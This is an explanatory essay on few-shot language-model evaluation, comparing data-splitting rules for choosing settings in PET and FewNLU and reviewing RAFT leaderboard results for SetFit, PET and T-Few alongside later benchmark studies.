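For PET, a setting is a combination of a pattern, a learning rate, a maximum training length and how often to check the model during training. A task with six patterns has 48 settings, so trying them all on four splits requires 192 training runs.

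The rule for splitting the labels is the main choice. Zheng and colleagues compared cross-validation and minimum description length, the two criteria that Perez and colleagues had tested, with a rule of their own called Multi-Splits. It shuffles the labelled examples, cuts them into two parts of fixed size, and repeats this from scratch for each run. With 64 labels and four runs, the sizes are:

| Rule | Training examples in each run | Development examples in each run |
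|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 48 | 16 |
| Minimum description length | 32, 40, 48 and 56 | 8 |
| Multi-Splits | 32 | 32 |

Training on more of the 64 examples usually produces a better model, and one closer to the final model, which the user will train on all 64. But a larger development set makes it easier to tell a good setting from a bad one. At 80 per cent accuracy, a single development score has a standard error of 14 points with 8 examples, 10 with 16 and 7 with 32. Averaging over the four runs reduces these errors, but they remain large compared with the differences between many settings.

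Zheng and colleagues also tried three other ways to split the labelled examples. Bagging draws 32 training examples with replacement, which gives about 25 different ones, and uses the remaining 39 or so for development. Random sampling draws the training and development sets independently, so on average half of the development examples are also training examples, which the model may have memorised. Model-informed splitting uses BERT to sort the examples into two dissimilar groups, then trains on one and evaluates on the other.

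### Which rule chose best

Zheng and colleagues judged the rules by three criteria. The first was the test score of the chosen setting. The second was the rank correlation between development and test scores across all the settings, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The third was how stable these results were as the number of runs changed.

These are the averages for PET with DeBERTa on seven FewGLUE tasks, with 64 labels in total per task and four runs:

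| Rule | Test score | Development–test correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 79.00 | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation | 78.72 | 0.44 |
| Bagging | 77.62 | 0.67 |
| Minimum description length | 77.00 | 0.37 |
| Random sampling | 76.89 | 0.61 |
| Model-informed splitting | 75.44 | 0.57 |

Multi-Splits' average score is only 0.28 points higher than cross-validation's. On single tasks, its scores had standard deviations of 0.8 to 4.9 points over the four runs. These figures give a rough standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference between the two averages, so the test scores don't show which rule is better. Because Multi-Splits trained on 32 examples and cross-validation on 48, the scores also suggest that training on a third fewer examples did little harm.

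The difference in correlation is much larger, but it varies by task:

| Task | Cross-validation | Multi-Splits |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −0.05 | 0.71 |
| RTE | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| WiC | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| CB | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| MultiRC | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| WSC | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| COPA | 0.57 | 0.90 |

All six rules do fairly well on RTE, probably because its patterns differ so much that even a poor development set is enough to identify the bad ones. None has a correlation above 0.40 on WSC.

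A low correlation does not always lead to a worse score. On BoolQ, cross-validation ranked the settings no better than chance, yet the setting it chose scored 82.71, against 82.67 for Multi-Splits. Selection matters when scores vary widely between settings, as they do on RTE.

Zheng and colleagues attribute cross-validation's weaker correlation to its having less development data, but I think the choice of stopping point is a likelier explanation. Over four runs, cross-validation has 64 development scores per setting and Multi-Splits has 128, but many of the 128 are repeats. Four random halves leave out about four of the 64 examples and use about 20 of them three or four times. If each setting produced one fixed model, cross-validation's average would be slightly more precise than that of Multi-Splits. However, the development examples also determine when to stop each run, and the procedure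 checks a run 25 or 50 times. The best of 50 checks depends more on luck with the 16 development examples in cross-validation than with the 32 in Multi-Splits.

The results for leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on 63 examples and checks on the remaining one, fit this explanation. Its correlation was −0.51 on RTE and −0.80 on BoolQ, and its RTE score was 63.9, compared with 77.8 for four-part cross-validation. A model checked 50 times against a single example will probably get it right at least once even if its training is unstable, so erratic settings can look as good as reliable ones, or better.

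With 32 labels instead of 64, cross-validation had the higher test score (74.6 against 73.6), while Multi-Splits still had the higher correlation (0.57 against 0.31). Zheng and colleagues write that the number of labels does not affect their conclusion, but this is true only of the correlation. With just 16 examples to train on, Multi-Splits may begin to lose more from having less training data than it gains from better selection.

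Researchers using Multi-Splits can add as many runs as their compute allows, because the training and development parts both stay at 32 examples. With cross-validation, going from 4 runs to 16 cuts each development part from 16 examples to 4. In tests with 2, 4, 8 and 16 runs on three tasks, the results of Multi-Splits changed least among the methods compared.

### What happened to the published scores

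Zheng and colleagues then used Multi-Splits to re-evaluate several methods. Besides PET, its variant iPET and ADAPET, they included P-tuning, which replaces the words of a prompt with numbers that training can adjust, and FlipDA, which trains on additional examples generated from the labelled ones. The table shows the earlier and new scores with ALBERT:

| Method | RTE | WiC | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
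| PET | 69.8 → 72.83 | 52.4 → 53.87 | 95.0 → 81.75 |
| ADAPET | 76.5 → 74.28 | 54.4 → 58.07 | 89.0 → 81.75 |
| P-tuning | 76.5 → 63.27 | 56.3 → 55.49 | 87.0 → 85.25 |
| FlipDA | 70.67 → 70.85 | 54.08 → 57.17 | 89.17 → 87.50 |
| PET with extra gap-filling practice | 62.2 → 71.48 | 51.3 → 52.39 | 86.7 → 85.75 |
| iPET | 74.0 → 72.35 | 52.2 → 54.78 | 95.0 → 84.00 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations generally overestimated performance on RTE and COPA. All six scores fell on COPA, but three of the six rose on RTE and five rose on WiC. Stricter rules for development data don't always lower a score, because choosing a suitable pattern can raise it.

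The largest fall, PET's 13 points on COPA, is partly a change of method. The 95.0 came from PET's full procedure, with its ensemble and final classifier, while the new score comes from models with a single pattern. Several results from other experiments fall in between:

- Without the final classifier, Schick and Schütze's ensemble scored 90.0.
- Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, the paper that introduced ADAPET, trained PET with a single pattern. It scored 89.0, but they had picked the pattern on the full validation set.
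- *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), which introduced P-tuning, reports an average of 85.3 over PET's patterns, with 32 development examples and no ensemble. (It also reports 83.3 for the best pattern, which cannot be lower than the average, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

COPA has only 100 validation questions, so chance also affects validation scores. Even in the original evaluation, PET scored 90.8 on the hidden test set.

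P-tuning's score on RTE may have fallen because of too little training as well as a fairer evaluation. *GPT Understands, Too* gave P-tuning 3,500 training steps because adjusting the prompt takes longer, while Zheng and colleagues allowed at most 500. Bias against P-tuning is an unlikely explanation, since five of its seven developers also worked on FewNLU.

The new evaluation also reversed the order of ADAPET and P-tuning on two tasks, with P-tuning now ahead on COPA and ADAPET on WiC. Both new leads are only about 1.5 times their standard errors, and ADAPET's old lead on COPA was two questions out of 100, so neither set of scores is precise enough to rank the two methods on these tasks. On RTE, however, a tie at 76.5 became an 11-point lead for ADAPET, which is too large for the choice of splits to explain.

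The old and new evaluations also had different label budgets. Zheng and colleagues say that they trained on 32 labels, and PET's new DeBERTa scores are identical to those in the 64-label Multi-Splits experiment. The re-evaluation must therefore have used 32 labels for training and another 32 for development in each run:

| Method | Labels in the original evaluation | Labels in the re-evaluation |
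|---|---|---|
| PET | 32, with settings from earlier work | 64 |
| P-tuning | 64, split once | 64, split four times |
| ADAPET | 32, plus the full validation set | 64 |

Only P-tuning kept the same number of labelled examples. PET had twice as many as before, but no unlabelled texts. ADAPET had fewer, because Zheng and colleagues did not tune it on the full validation set, as Tam and colleagues had. Tam and colleagues had justified using the full set by assuming that PET's settings, which they copied, had been chosen on it too. The new comparison puts all the methods on equal terms, but the change in any one score reflects several differences at once.

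The gap between methods also depends on the language model. ADAPET beat PET by 3.7 points on average with ALBERT, but the two methods scored 79.01 and 79.00 with DeBERTa.

Zheng and colleagues appear to relax their own rule for the highest score they report. They tried all 50 combinations of five methods, five ways of training and an optional extra training objective, and reported the best result for each task. These results average 85.4, less than three points below RoBERTa trained on the full datasets. If they chose the best combination for each task by test score, as they seem to have done, a user with 64 labelled examples should expect a lower score.

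### Why new splits are not new draws

The standard deviations in *FewNLU* measure variation across different splits of the same 64 examples. Results may change much more with a different set of 64. Two random halves of the same 64 share 16 training examples on average, and under four-part cross-validation any two training sets share 32 of their 48 examples. If the 64 examples include no difficult cases, every split lacks them.

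The variance formula for independent draws therefore doesn't apply. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, use a version with an additional term. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the score from one split of a fresh labelled set, and $\tau$ the covariance between the scores from two splits of the same set. The average over $K$ splits then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

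Adding splits shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 4 points and that scores from two splits of the same set have a correlation of 0.5. The scores from four splits will typically have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 for their mean. The true standard error is 3.2, and even a thousand splits would only reduce it to 2.8.

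Repeated splitting is still useful for estimating how well a method performs on the available data. By a common approximation, using more than five splits adds little when each holds out a fifth of the data. In Eve and colleagues' experiments on real data, 20 splits reduced the error from having limited test examples as much as a test set up to 11 times larger would have. However, their measure leaves out the variation from training on different examples, which is often the larger problem when there are only a few.

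A benchmark can use several labelled sets and split each one several times. With five sets, four splits and 48 settings, PET would need 960 training runs per task. Gao and colleagues reduced the number of runs by drawing five sets and splitting each only once, which still measures the variation between draws but makes each choice of settings less reliable.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies support the view that a handful of development examples is too few to rank settings reliably. None of them compares Multi-Splits with cross-validation, so the case for preferring Multi-Splits still depends on *FewNLU*.

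Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts for three small open models on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. With 50 questions, the average rank correlation between two random samples ranged from 0.28 to 0.76, depending on the model and task. Two noisy rankings agree less with each other than with the true one, so these figures correspond to correlations of very roughly 0.5 to 0.9 with the true ranking, a range that includes Multi-Splits' 0.72. Even with 200 questions, two samples agreed on the best prompt at most 30 per cent of the time. Most of the reordering was among prompts of similar quality, so choosing the wrong one often makes little difference to performance.

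They also tried penalising prompts whose scores varied between samples. This raised accuracy in six of 18 comparisons, lowered it in four and made no difference in eight, which is weak support for the idea.

*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) shows how quickly a ranking can deteriorate when it is based on fewer tasks. It describes a search over 60 versions of the software around a language model, with 130 validation tasks. Scores estimated from about 26 tasks (20 per cent) had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the full scores. With about nine tasks (7 per cent), the correlation fell to 0.13. The version chosen with nine tasks was still only 1.4 points below the best in its search, because the leading versions had similar scores.

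In image classification, a small development set can make tuning pointless. *LAMP* (2026) presents a method for adapting image models and tests it on satellite photographs, with four training images per class. With one validation image per class, the search for settings fell back on the plain baseline in 19 of 20 cases. With 540 validation images per class, 135 times the number of training images, it found settings that beat the baseline by 5.3 and 6.7 points on the two models tested.

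Tuning can also do harm. *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) compared 576 trained versions of an image classifier with the original, untrained version. When the validation set was small, picking the version with the best validation score gave a worse classifier than keeping the original. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed large tuning studies and found that in about 10 per cent of runs, the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried. Most of those studies had far more data than a few-shot task, so the risk is probably higher with 64 labels. A simple precaution is to keep the default unless another setting clearly beats it.

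A newer approach, from *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025), avoids holding examples back. The model predicts each labelled example before training on it, and the sum of the prediction losses is the score used to choose between settings. This is close to minimum description length, but the model keeps training instead of starting again for each part of the data. One run per setting therefore produces both the score and a model trained on every label.

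They used this approach to choose among 15 combinations of learning rate and training length on 23 reasoning tasks. With 30 labelled examples in total, their largest model averaged 72.3 per cent when they fine-tuned it on prompts that contained examples. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 62.6 and prompting alone 64.6, even though the prompting score was the best from several numbers of examples. A method can therefore do well when all its tuning labels come from those 30 examples, but this doesn't show that the approach picks better settings than Multi-Splits would. Early predictions count as much as later ones, so the approach may favour a setting that learns quickly from the first few examples over one that ends up more accurate.

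In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend training a model with every setting and averaging the models' predictions, instead of choosing one setting. Across ten tasks drawn from the satellite photographs, each with one training image per class, the best learning rate for the main part of the network varied 25-fold. Cross-validation is impossible with one image per class, and with slightly more it did worse than settings tuned for the dataset as a whole. Nine settings scored between 42.5 and 71.0 on the satellite photographs, and averaging their predictions scored 70.2. On aircraft photographs, averaging scored 63.4 and the best single setting scored 61.9.

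This resembles PET's use of several patterns at once, and it takes fewer training runs than a search. Nine settings need nine runs, compared with 36 for Multi-Splits with four splits. Someone still has to choose the settings, and Luo and colleagues centred theirs on values tuned on a separate dataset. Combining too freely can also lower scores. In *FewNLU*, iPET scored 83.1 on RTE with only the pattern that did best in development, and 71.5 with all the patterns combined.

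## Whether deployment-like benchmarks lead to different conclusions

The RAFT paper argues that ordinary few-shot benchmarks do not show how much a better method would help in practical work. If so, methods that do well on GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks should sometimes help less than expected on RAFT, or help on unexpected tasks. The systems added to the RAFT leaderboard after GPT-3 allow a partial check. They ranked in much the same order as on the academic datasets, but their gains on RAFT were larger and came from different kinds of task.

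### RAFT scores after 2021

GPT-3 averaged 62.7 on RAFT, and the crowdworkers averaged 73.5 (macro F1, multiplied by 100). SetFit, which fine-tunes a sentence-embedding model, raised the best automatic score to 66.9, and PET raised it to 69.6. In 2022, T-Few reached 75.8, the first score above the crowdworkers'.

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, built T-Few on T0, a language model with 11 billion weights that had already trained on many labelled datasets rewritten as instructions. T-Few leaves those weights unchanged and learns a small set of multipliers instead. If $x$ is a list of activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes for a text) and $l$ is a learned list of the same length, T-Few replaces $x$ with

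$$l \odot x$$

which multiplies each activation by its own number. Every multiplier starts at 1, so the model initially behaves as before. The multipliers first train on T0's own datasets and then on the few labelled examples. Besides the usual loss, which rewards the right answer, T-Few uses one that penalises wrong answers and one that stops short answers from having an advantage over long ones. Fine-tuning took about half an hour per dataset and cost around $2.

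| Task | SetFit | PET | T-Few | T-Few minus GPT-3 | T-Few minus crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE Corpus V2 | 72.6 | 82.2 | 80.4 | +11.8 | −2.6 |
| Banking77 | 53.8 | 59.3 | 69.5 | +39.6 | +8.8 |
| NeurIPS impact statement risks | 87.2 | 85.7 | 83.3 | +15.4 | −2.4 |
| OneStopEnglish | 52.1 | 64.6 | 67.6 | +24.5 | +3.0 |
| Overruling | 90.7 | 90.8 | 95.0 | +1.3 | +3.3 |
| Semiconductor org types | 68.2 | 81.6 | 91.5 | +14.6 | +0.7 |
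| Systematic Review Inclusion | 49.3 | 49.3 | 50.8 | −0.8 | +4.0 |
| TAI safety research | 62.8 | 63.8 | 73.6 | +8.0 | +12.7 |
| Terms of Service | 62.0 | 57.6 | 75.0 | +17.6 | +12.3 |
| TweetEval Hate | 53.2 | 48.3 | 58.6 | +6.0 | −13.6 |
| Twitter complaints | 83.7 | 82.4 | 87.9 | +5.8 | −1.8 |
| Average | 66.9 | 69.6 | 75.8 | +13.1 | +2.3 |

### Which academic gains carried over

Fine-tuning a smaller model had already outperformed prompting GPT-3 on academic datasets. PET scored 74.0 on SuperGLUE, compared with 71.8 for GPT-3, and T-Few averaged 72.4 on 11 academic test sets, compared with 66.6 for GPT-3. RAFT led to the same conclusion, with larger gaps of 6.9 points for PET and 13.1 for T-Few. This is weak evidence that academic results predict RAFT results, though, because GPT-3 would rank last of the three methods one time in three by chance.

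The academic results were a poor guide to where T-Few would help. T-Few beat GPT-3 on ten of RAFT's 11 tasks, none of which is natural language inference. Five of the 11 academic test sets are natural language inference, and they account for 61.0 of the 63.5 points in T-Few's total lead over GPT-3. On the other six, T-Few led by an average of only 0.4 points, so a cautious reader would have expected little improvement on RAFT.

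Some of the improvement over GPT-3 came from avoiding the limits of its short prompt. Banking77 and OneStopEnglish account for almost half of T-Few's total lead on RAFT. GPT-3's prompt was too short to fit enough examples for Banking77's 77 labels or whole articles from OneStopEnglish. On the remaining nine tasks, T-Few's average lead was 8.9 points. PET's lead was even more concentrated, coming entirely from Banking77, OneStopEnglish and the tasks on medical sentences and impact statements. On the other seven tasks, PET averaged 0.9 points below GPT-3. SuperGLUE could not have shown much of this because its texts are short and its tasks have few classes, which supports RAFT's choice of tasks.

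T-Few's training settings also carried over. Liu and colleagues developed them on academic datasets with a smaller version of T0, then used them on RAFT. They describe this as applying the method without task-specific changes, but they made an exception for Banking77. With 77 possible answers, the loss that penalises wrong answers needed too much memory, so they switched it off and listed all the labels in the input. The number of classes prompted this change, so it does not amount to tuning on extra labels.

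No method did well on two of the tasks. On the hate-speech tweets, PET scored below both GPT-3 and the much smaller GPT-Neo, which had scored 55.4 in 2021. On Systematic Review Inclusion, SetFit and PET both scored 49.3, the same as a system that rejects every paper, and T-Few scored only 1.5 points higher. Only one of that task's 50 training examples was positive, so even a better method would have had little to learn from.

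### Did T-Few outperform people?

Liu and colleagues describe T-Few's result as "super-human performance". T-Few beat the crowdworkers on seven of the 11 tasks, but its lead in the average depends on two tasks, the AI safety papers and the terms of service. On the other nine combined, the crowdworkers were very slightly ahead.

RAFT marks both of those tasks as needing expertise, which the crowdworkers did not have. On the seven tasks that don't need expertise, T-Few averaged 72.7 and the crowdworkers 72.9. It is fairer to say that T-Few matched non-experts on ordinary tasks and beat them on some specialist ones. It is unknown how T-Few would compare with a lawyer or an AI safety researcher.

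T-Few's lead over the crowdworkers is also uncertain. If the 11 tasks are treated as a sample of similar tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the lead is 2.3 ± 5.1 points, which includes zero. T-Few's lead over PET is 6.1 ± 4.0 points, so RAFT gives better evidence that T-Few beats PET than that it beats people. The human score adds to the uncertainty because the crowdworkers labelled only 100 texts for most tasks. If macro F1 has about the same sampling error as accuracy, their average has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points.

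The screening task, by contrast, makes little difference to the comparison. The crowdworkers scored 46.8 on it, less than they would have scored by rejecting every paper, but giving them that higher score would raise their average only from 73.5 to 73.8.

Some of the answers counted as correct are judgement calls. According to Alex and colleagues, three contractors labelled each impact statement, the majority answer counted, and the labels will contain human biases. A crowdworker who reads a borderline statement differently is marked wrong. Fine-tuning on 50 examples can teach a model the labellers' habits. This is useful if the labels are the user's own, but a model that agrees more often with a particular group of labellers doesn't necessarily have better judgement.

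#### Leaked labels and test texts

For nine of RAFT's tasks, the test labels are available elsewhere on the internet. They could have reached a model through its training data even if nobody meant to cheat. The two exceptions are the impact statements and the semiconductor organisations, which make a useful comparison:

| T-Few's average lead over | The two tasks with unpublished labels | The nine tasks with public labels |
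|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | +15.0 | +12.6 |
| Crowdworkers | −0.9 | +2.9 |

T-Few's advantage over GPT-3 was at least as large on tasks with unpublished labels, so leaked labels probably do not explain it. The comparison with crowdworkers does less to rule out leakage, but two tasks, one with only 150 test texts, are too few to show that leakage helped.

The risk is greater for newer models, whose developers collected training text years after these datasets appeared. A high score from such a model on the nine public tasks could partly reflect memorization. Testing it on newly written texts would reduce this risk.

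PET had a different advantage because Schick and Schütze trained its final classifier on the unlabelled test texts, which RAFT allows. Its score may therefore be higher than it would be on new texts. This concern does not apply to T-Few, which has the top score, because its training procedure uses only the labelled examples.

### What hidden labels cost

Keeping test labels private makes it harder to tune a system on them. It also prevents researchers from finding out why a system succeeded or failed. PET's result on Banking77 is a good example. PET normally needs a single word for each class, which does not work for 77 detailed types of query, so Schick and Schütze made several changes:

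- They turned the task into yes/no questions about whether a query belonged to a given type. Each training example produced one pair with the right type and four with wrong ones.
- They used the resulting models to train an ordinary classifier with 77 outputs, because asking 77 questions about every query would have been slow.
- They ran a second round of training, using the two unlabelled queries that best matched each type, so that every type had some examples.

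PET scored 59.3, almost twice GPT-3's 29.9 and close to the crowdworkers' 60.7. The leaderboard doesn't show which changes helped. Testing a version without one of them (an ablation) would have required another submission, and RAFT scored only one a week. The three datasets in Schick and Schütze's controlled experiments weren't suitable for the ablations either, because none had a similar structure.

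Ablation results from other datasets may not carry over to RAFT. On the academic datasets, T-Few scored 1.6 points lower without pretraining its multipliers, 4.1 lower without its two extra loss terms, and only 2.7 lower without any of these. The components affect one another, so their separate contributions on RAFT could be quite different.

Hidden labels also rule out error analysis. T-Few scored 13.6 points below the crowdworkers on hate speech, but researchers cannot see whether it missed sarcasm, misapplied the definition or flagged ordinary insults, which would each need a different solution.

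Because RAFT has entrants upload only their predictions, Schick and Schütze could not make a fair comparison with SetFit, which was then second among the automatic systems. They could find no information on it, including which language model it used or whether it was trained on extra data.

FewCLUE avoids some of these problems by providing a public test set alongside its private one. A leaderboard could also report which classes a system confuses without revealing the label of any particular text. Once a leaderboard closes, its operators have little reason to keep the labels private. Publishing RAFT's test labels would let researchers use its full test sets again.

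### RAFT and current models

The scores from 2021 and 2022 do not measure what models can do in late 2026. The leaderboard is closed, so a team can test a new model only on the 50 public examples for each task or on labels from the original datasets. Neither option gives a result directly comparable with the old leaderboard. On 50 examples, an accuracy of 80 per cent for a single task also has a standard error of 5.7 points.

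*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which introduced Stanford's HELM project in 2022, measured accuracy, fairness, efficiency and four other qualities on 16 core scenarios, including RAFT. In December 2023, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a smaller version that does not include RAFT. The HELM software went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* documentation.

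Newer evaluations often give the model no examples. Stanford CRFM (2025) used zero-shot prompts for an Arabic leaderboard published in December 2025 because the models "did not need few-shot prompting" and to make the tasks harder. Zero-shot tests measure what a model can do from instructions alone, so a user with 50 labelled examples can't learn from the results how much those examples could help.

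### Later tests on natural work

HELM Lite includes LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks, but uses only five of them to reduce computation. Each prompt contains five examples in total, or as many as fit. HELM Lite draws one set of examples, whereas the original HELM drew three, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes individual results more variable.

GPT-4 came first on these legal tasks and also overall, so the legal tasks would not have changed the choice of model. Some other tasks would have changed it, since GPT-4 Turbo was best on medical licensing questions and Yi 34B, a smaller model, was best at answering questions about stories. Five legal tasks are too few to show how often specialist work changes a ranking.

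The rules for accepting answers can also affect how models rank. HELM Lite marks a correct answer wrong if it is in the wrong format. Liang and colleagues think this is reasonable when another program has to read the output, but the format matters little when a person reads it. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 partly because it followed the format less well, so someone reading the answers might have preferred a different model than someone building software would.

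#### Political texts

Political scientists often sort documents into categories of their own. Wang, Qu and Ye (2024), in *Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research*, tested GPT-4o on such tasks with up to two examples per class in the prompt. They compared it with RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, fine-tuned on 200 to 1,000 examples in total:

| Task | GPT-4o, best prompt setting | RoBERTa, 200 examples | RoBERTa, 1,000 examples |
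|---|---|---|---|
| Economic news, two classes | 73.8 | 71.1 | 73.9 |
| Party manifestos, eight classes | 48.8 | 53.9 | 58.2 |
| New Zealand parliamentary speeches, eight classes | 41.3 | 49.0 | 61.7 |

GPT-4o matched RoBERTa on the two-class task but fell behind on the others, where examples in the prompt barely helped. This may be partly because a class name like "Fabric of Society" has a project-specific meaning that is hard to infer from the name alone, whereas "Positive" needs little explanation.

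The comparison shows that good results on a simple sentiment task can be a poor guide to performance on a researcher's own categories. However, it favours RoBERTa, which had at least 200 training labels and another 300 for choosing its learning rate, while the longest eight-class prompt used 16 labels. It therefore does not show which method would perform better with the same number of labels.

#### Sales calls

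Results on business conversations disagree most sharply with academic results. Rotman, Kopilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions*, used transcripts of 50 real sales calls, each lasting 30 to 90 minutes. Three trained annotators marked where customers discussed five subjects, such as their business goals or who would make the buying decision. The model's task was to determine whether a short segment mentioned a given subject.

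They tested five language models with 0, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 examples in total, drawing five sets of examples for each number above zero. With ordinary few-shot prompts, macro F1 fell from 71.5 with no examples to 60.7 with 100. On Banking77, by contrast, adding randomly chosen examples kept raising accuracy in prompts with thousands of short queries. Segments of sales calls are much longer, at about 275 words each, and 100 of them filled roughly 25,000 tokens. Lack of space had caused the problem for GPT-3 on RAFT's long articles, but all five models here could read prompts of that length.

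Rotman and colleagues did better by having a model read the examples and write a description of the task, which replaced the examples in the prompt. With 100 examples, this scored 72.6, only 1.1 points above the zero-shot score, so a user might reasonably decide not to collect the labels. The researchers work for Gong, which sells software for analysing sales calls. The models they tested are no longer among the strongest, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

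The test's class balance is also artificial. Each draw kept the class proportions of the training set, which the researchers had chosen by aiming for 100 positive and 100 negative segments per subject. They came close for three of the five subjects. Real calls may contain far more negatives, which would produce many more false alarms. Suppose a system finds 80 per cent of the relevant segments and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. In a balanced set, 80 per cent of its flags are correct, but that falls to 17 per cent if only 5 per cent of segments are relevant.

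### What RAFT leaves out

RAFT's scores ignore the relative cost of different mistakes. In the earlier example of screening papers for a review, macro F1 favoured a system that found 31 of the 62 relevant papers, with nine false alarms, over one that found them all, with 138. If a missed paper costs $c_m$ and a false alarm $c_f$, the more thorough system is cheaper when

$$138\,c_f < 31\,c_m + 9\,c_f$$

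which is true if a missed paper costs more than about 4.2 times as much as a false alarm. Reading an irrelevant abstract takes a minute or two, while missing a relevant study can undermine a review, so most researchers would prefer the more thorough system.

RAFT's data also stay the same throughout. A bank that launches a new card will receive queries unlike its old examples, and complaints will mention new products. A random split of one collection cannot test how a system handles such changes. Rotman and colleagues went a little further by putting each call entirely in the training set or the test set, so a system could not benefit from having seen another part of the same conversation. Training on older calls and testing on newer ones would be stricter.

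Besides choosing useful examples, users can correct a misleading instruction. Rotman and colleagues asked five people to edit task descriptions that a model had written. Four people's edits improved the results, by up to 2.0 points, and the fifth person's made almost no difference. RAFT permits this kind of work but does not measure how much it contributes.

RAFT covers only classification, so a method's rank on it is little help in choosing a system to write summaries, letters or answers to questions.

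#### Knowing whether the system works

Schick and Schütze point out a more basic obstacle to using PET, which is that nobody knows in advance how well it will do on a new task. A user can check a random sample of its answers, but estimating an accuracy of 80 per cent to within five points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 250 labels, five times as many as RAFT provides for training.

Conformal prediction can show uncertainty about individual answers by giving a set of possible labels instead of one. The set is designed to include the right label at a chosen rate. The method uses the model's scores for the right labels in a group of labelled examples to set a threshold. For a new text, it keeps every label that meets the threshold. If the set contains both "complaint" and "no complaint", the user knows to read the tweet.

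*CAOS* (2026) tests this idea on nine RAFT tasks with Llama 2 7B, an old and fairly small model. Each method predicts a set of labels, which should include the right one 90 per cent of the time. The new method, also called CAOS, reached this target on seven tasks, and a simpler method reached it on four. CAOS also gave smaller, more useful sets on eight of the nine tasks.

Fifty labels limit how reliable such a method can be. In standard conformal prediction with $n$ labelled examples for calibration and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the true coverage varies from draw to draw. If no two scores are tied, it follows the distribution

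$$\text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 50 examples and a 90 per cent target, coverage averages 90.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. One user might therefore get 86 per cent coverage and another 94, and neither could tell which from their own 50 labels.

### Do the scores predict results in use?

Alex and colleagues meant RAFT to "track which model improvements translate into real-world benefits". Its results suggest that the average score is useful for choosing a method. T-Few had the best average of the 2021 and 2022 systems compared here. It was also the best automatic system on eight of the 11 tasks and came within four points of the best on the other three.

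The average is much less useful for predicting performance on a new task. T-Few averaged 75.8 on RAFT, but its scores on individual tasks ranged from 50.8 to 95.0. For a twelfth task of a similar kind, a 95 per cent prediction interval would extend about 32 points either side of the average, from 44 to beyond the maximum possible score. The average would therefore be almost no help in judging whether T-Few was good enough for that task.

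RAFT and the studies of political texts and sales calls measure agreement with existing labels. None of them measures whether a researcher finished a review sooner, a bank answered customers better or a sales team made better decisions, so a higher score on these natural texts doesn't show that a method would have been more useful.

Researchers could rank several methods on a benchmark, have organisations use each one on their own work, and check whether the benchmark ranking matches the ranking by time saved or harmful mistakes avoided. Including more methods makes a chance match less likely. Two unrelated rankings agree completely one time in six with three methods and one time in 120 with five.
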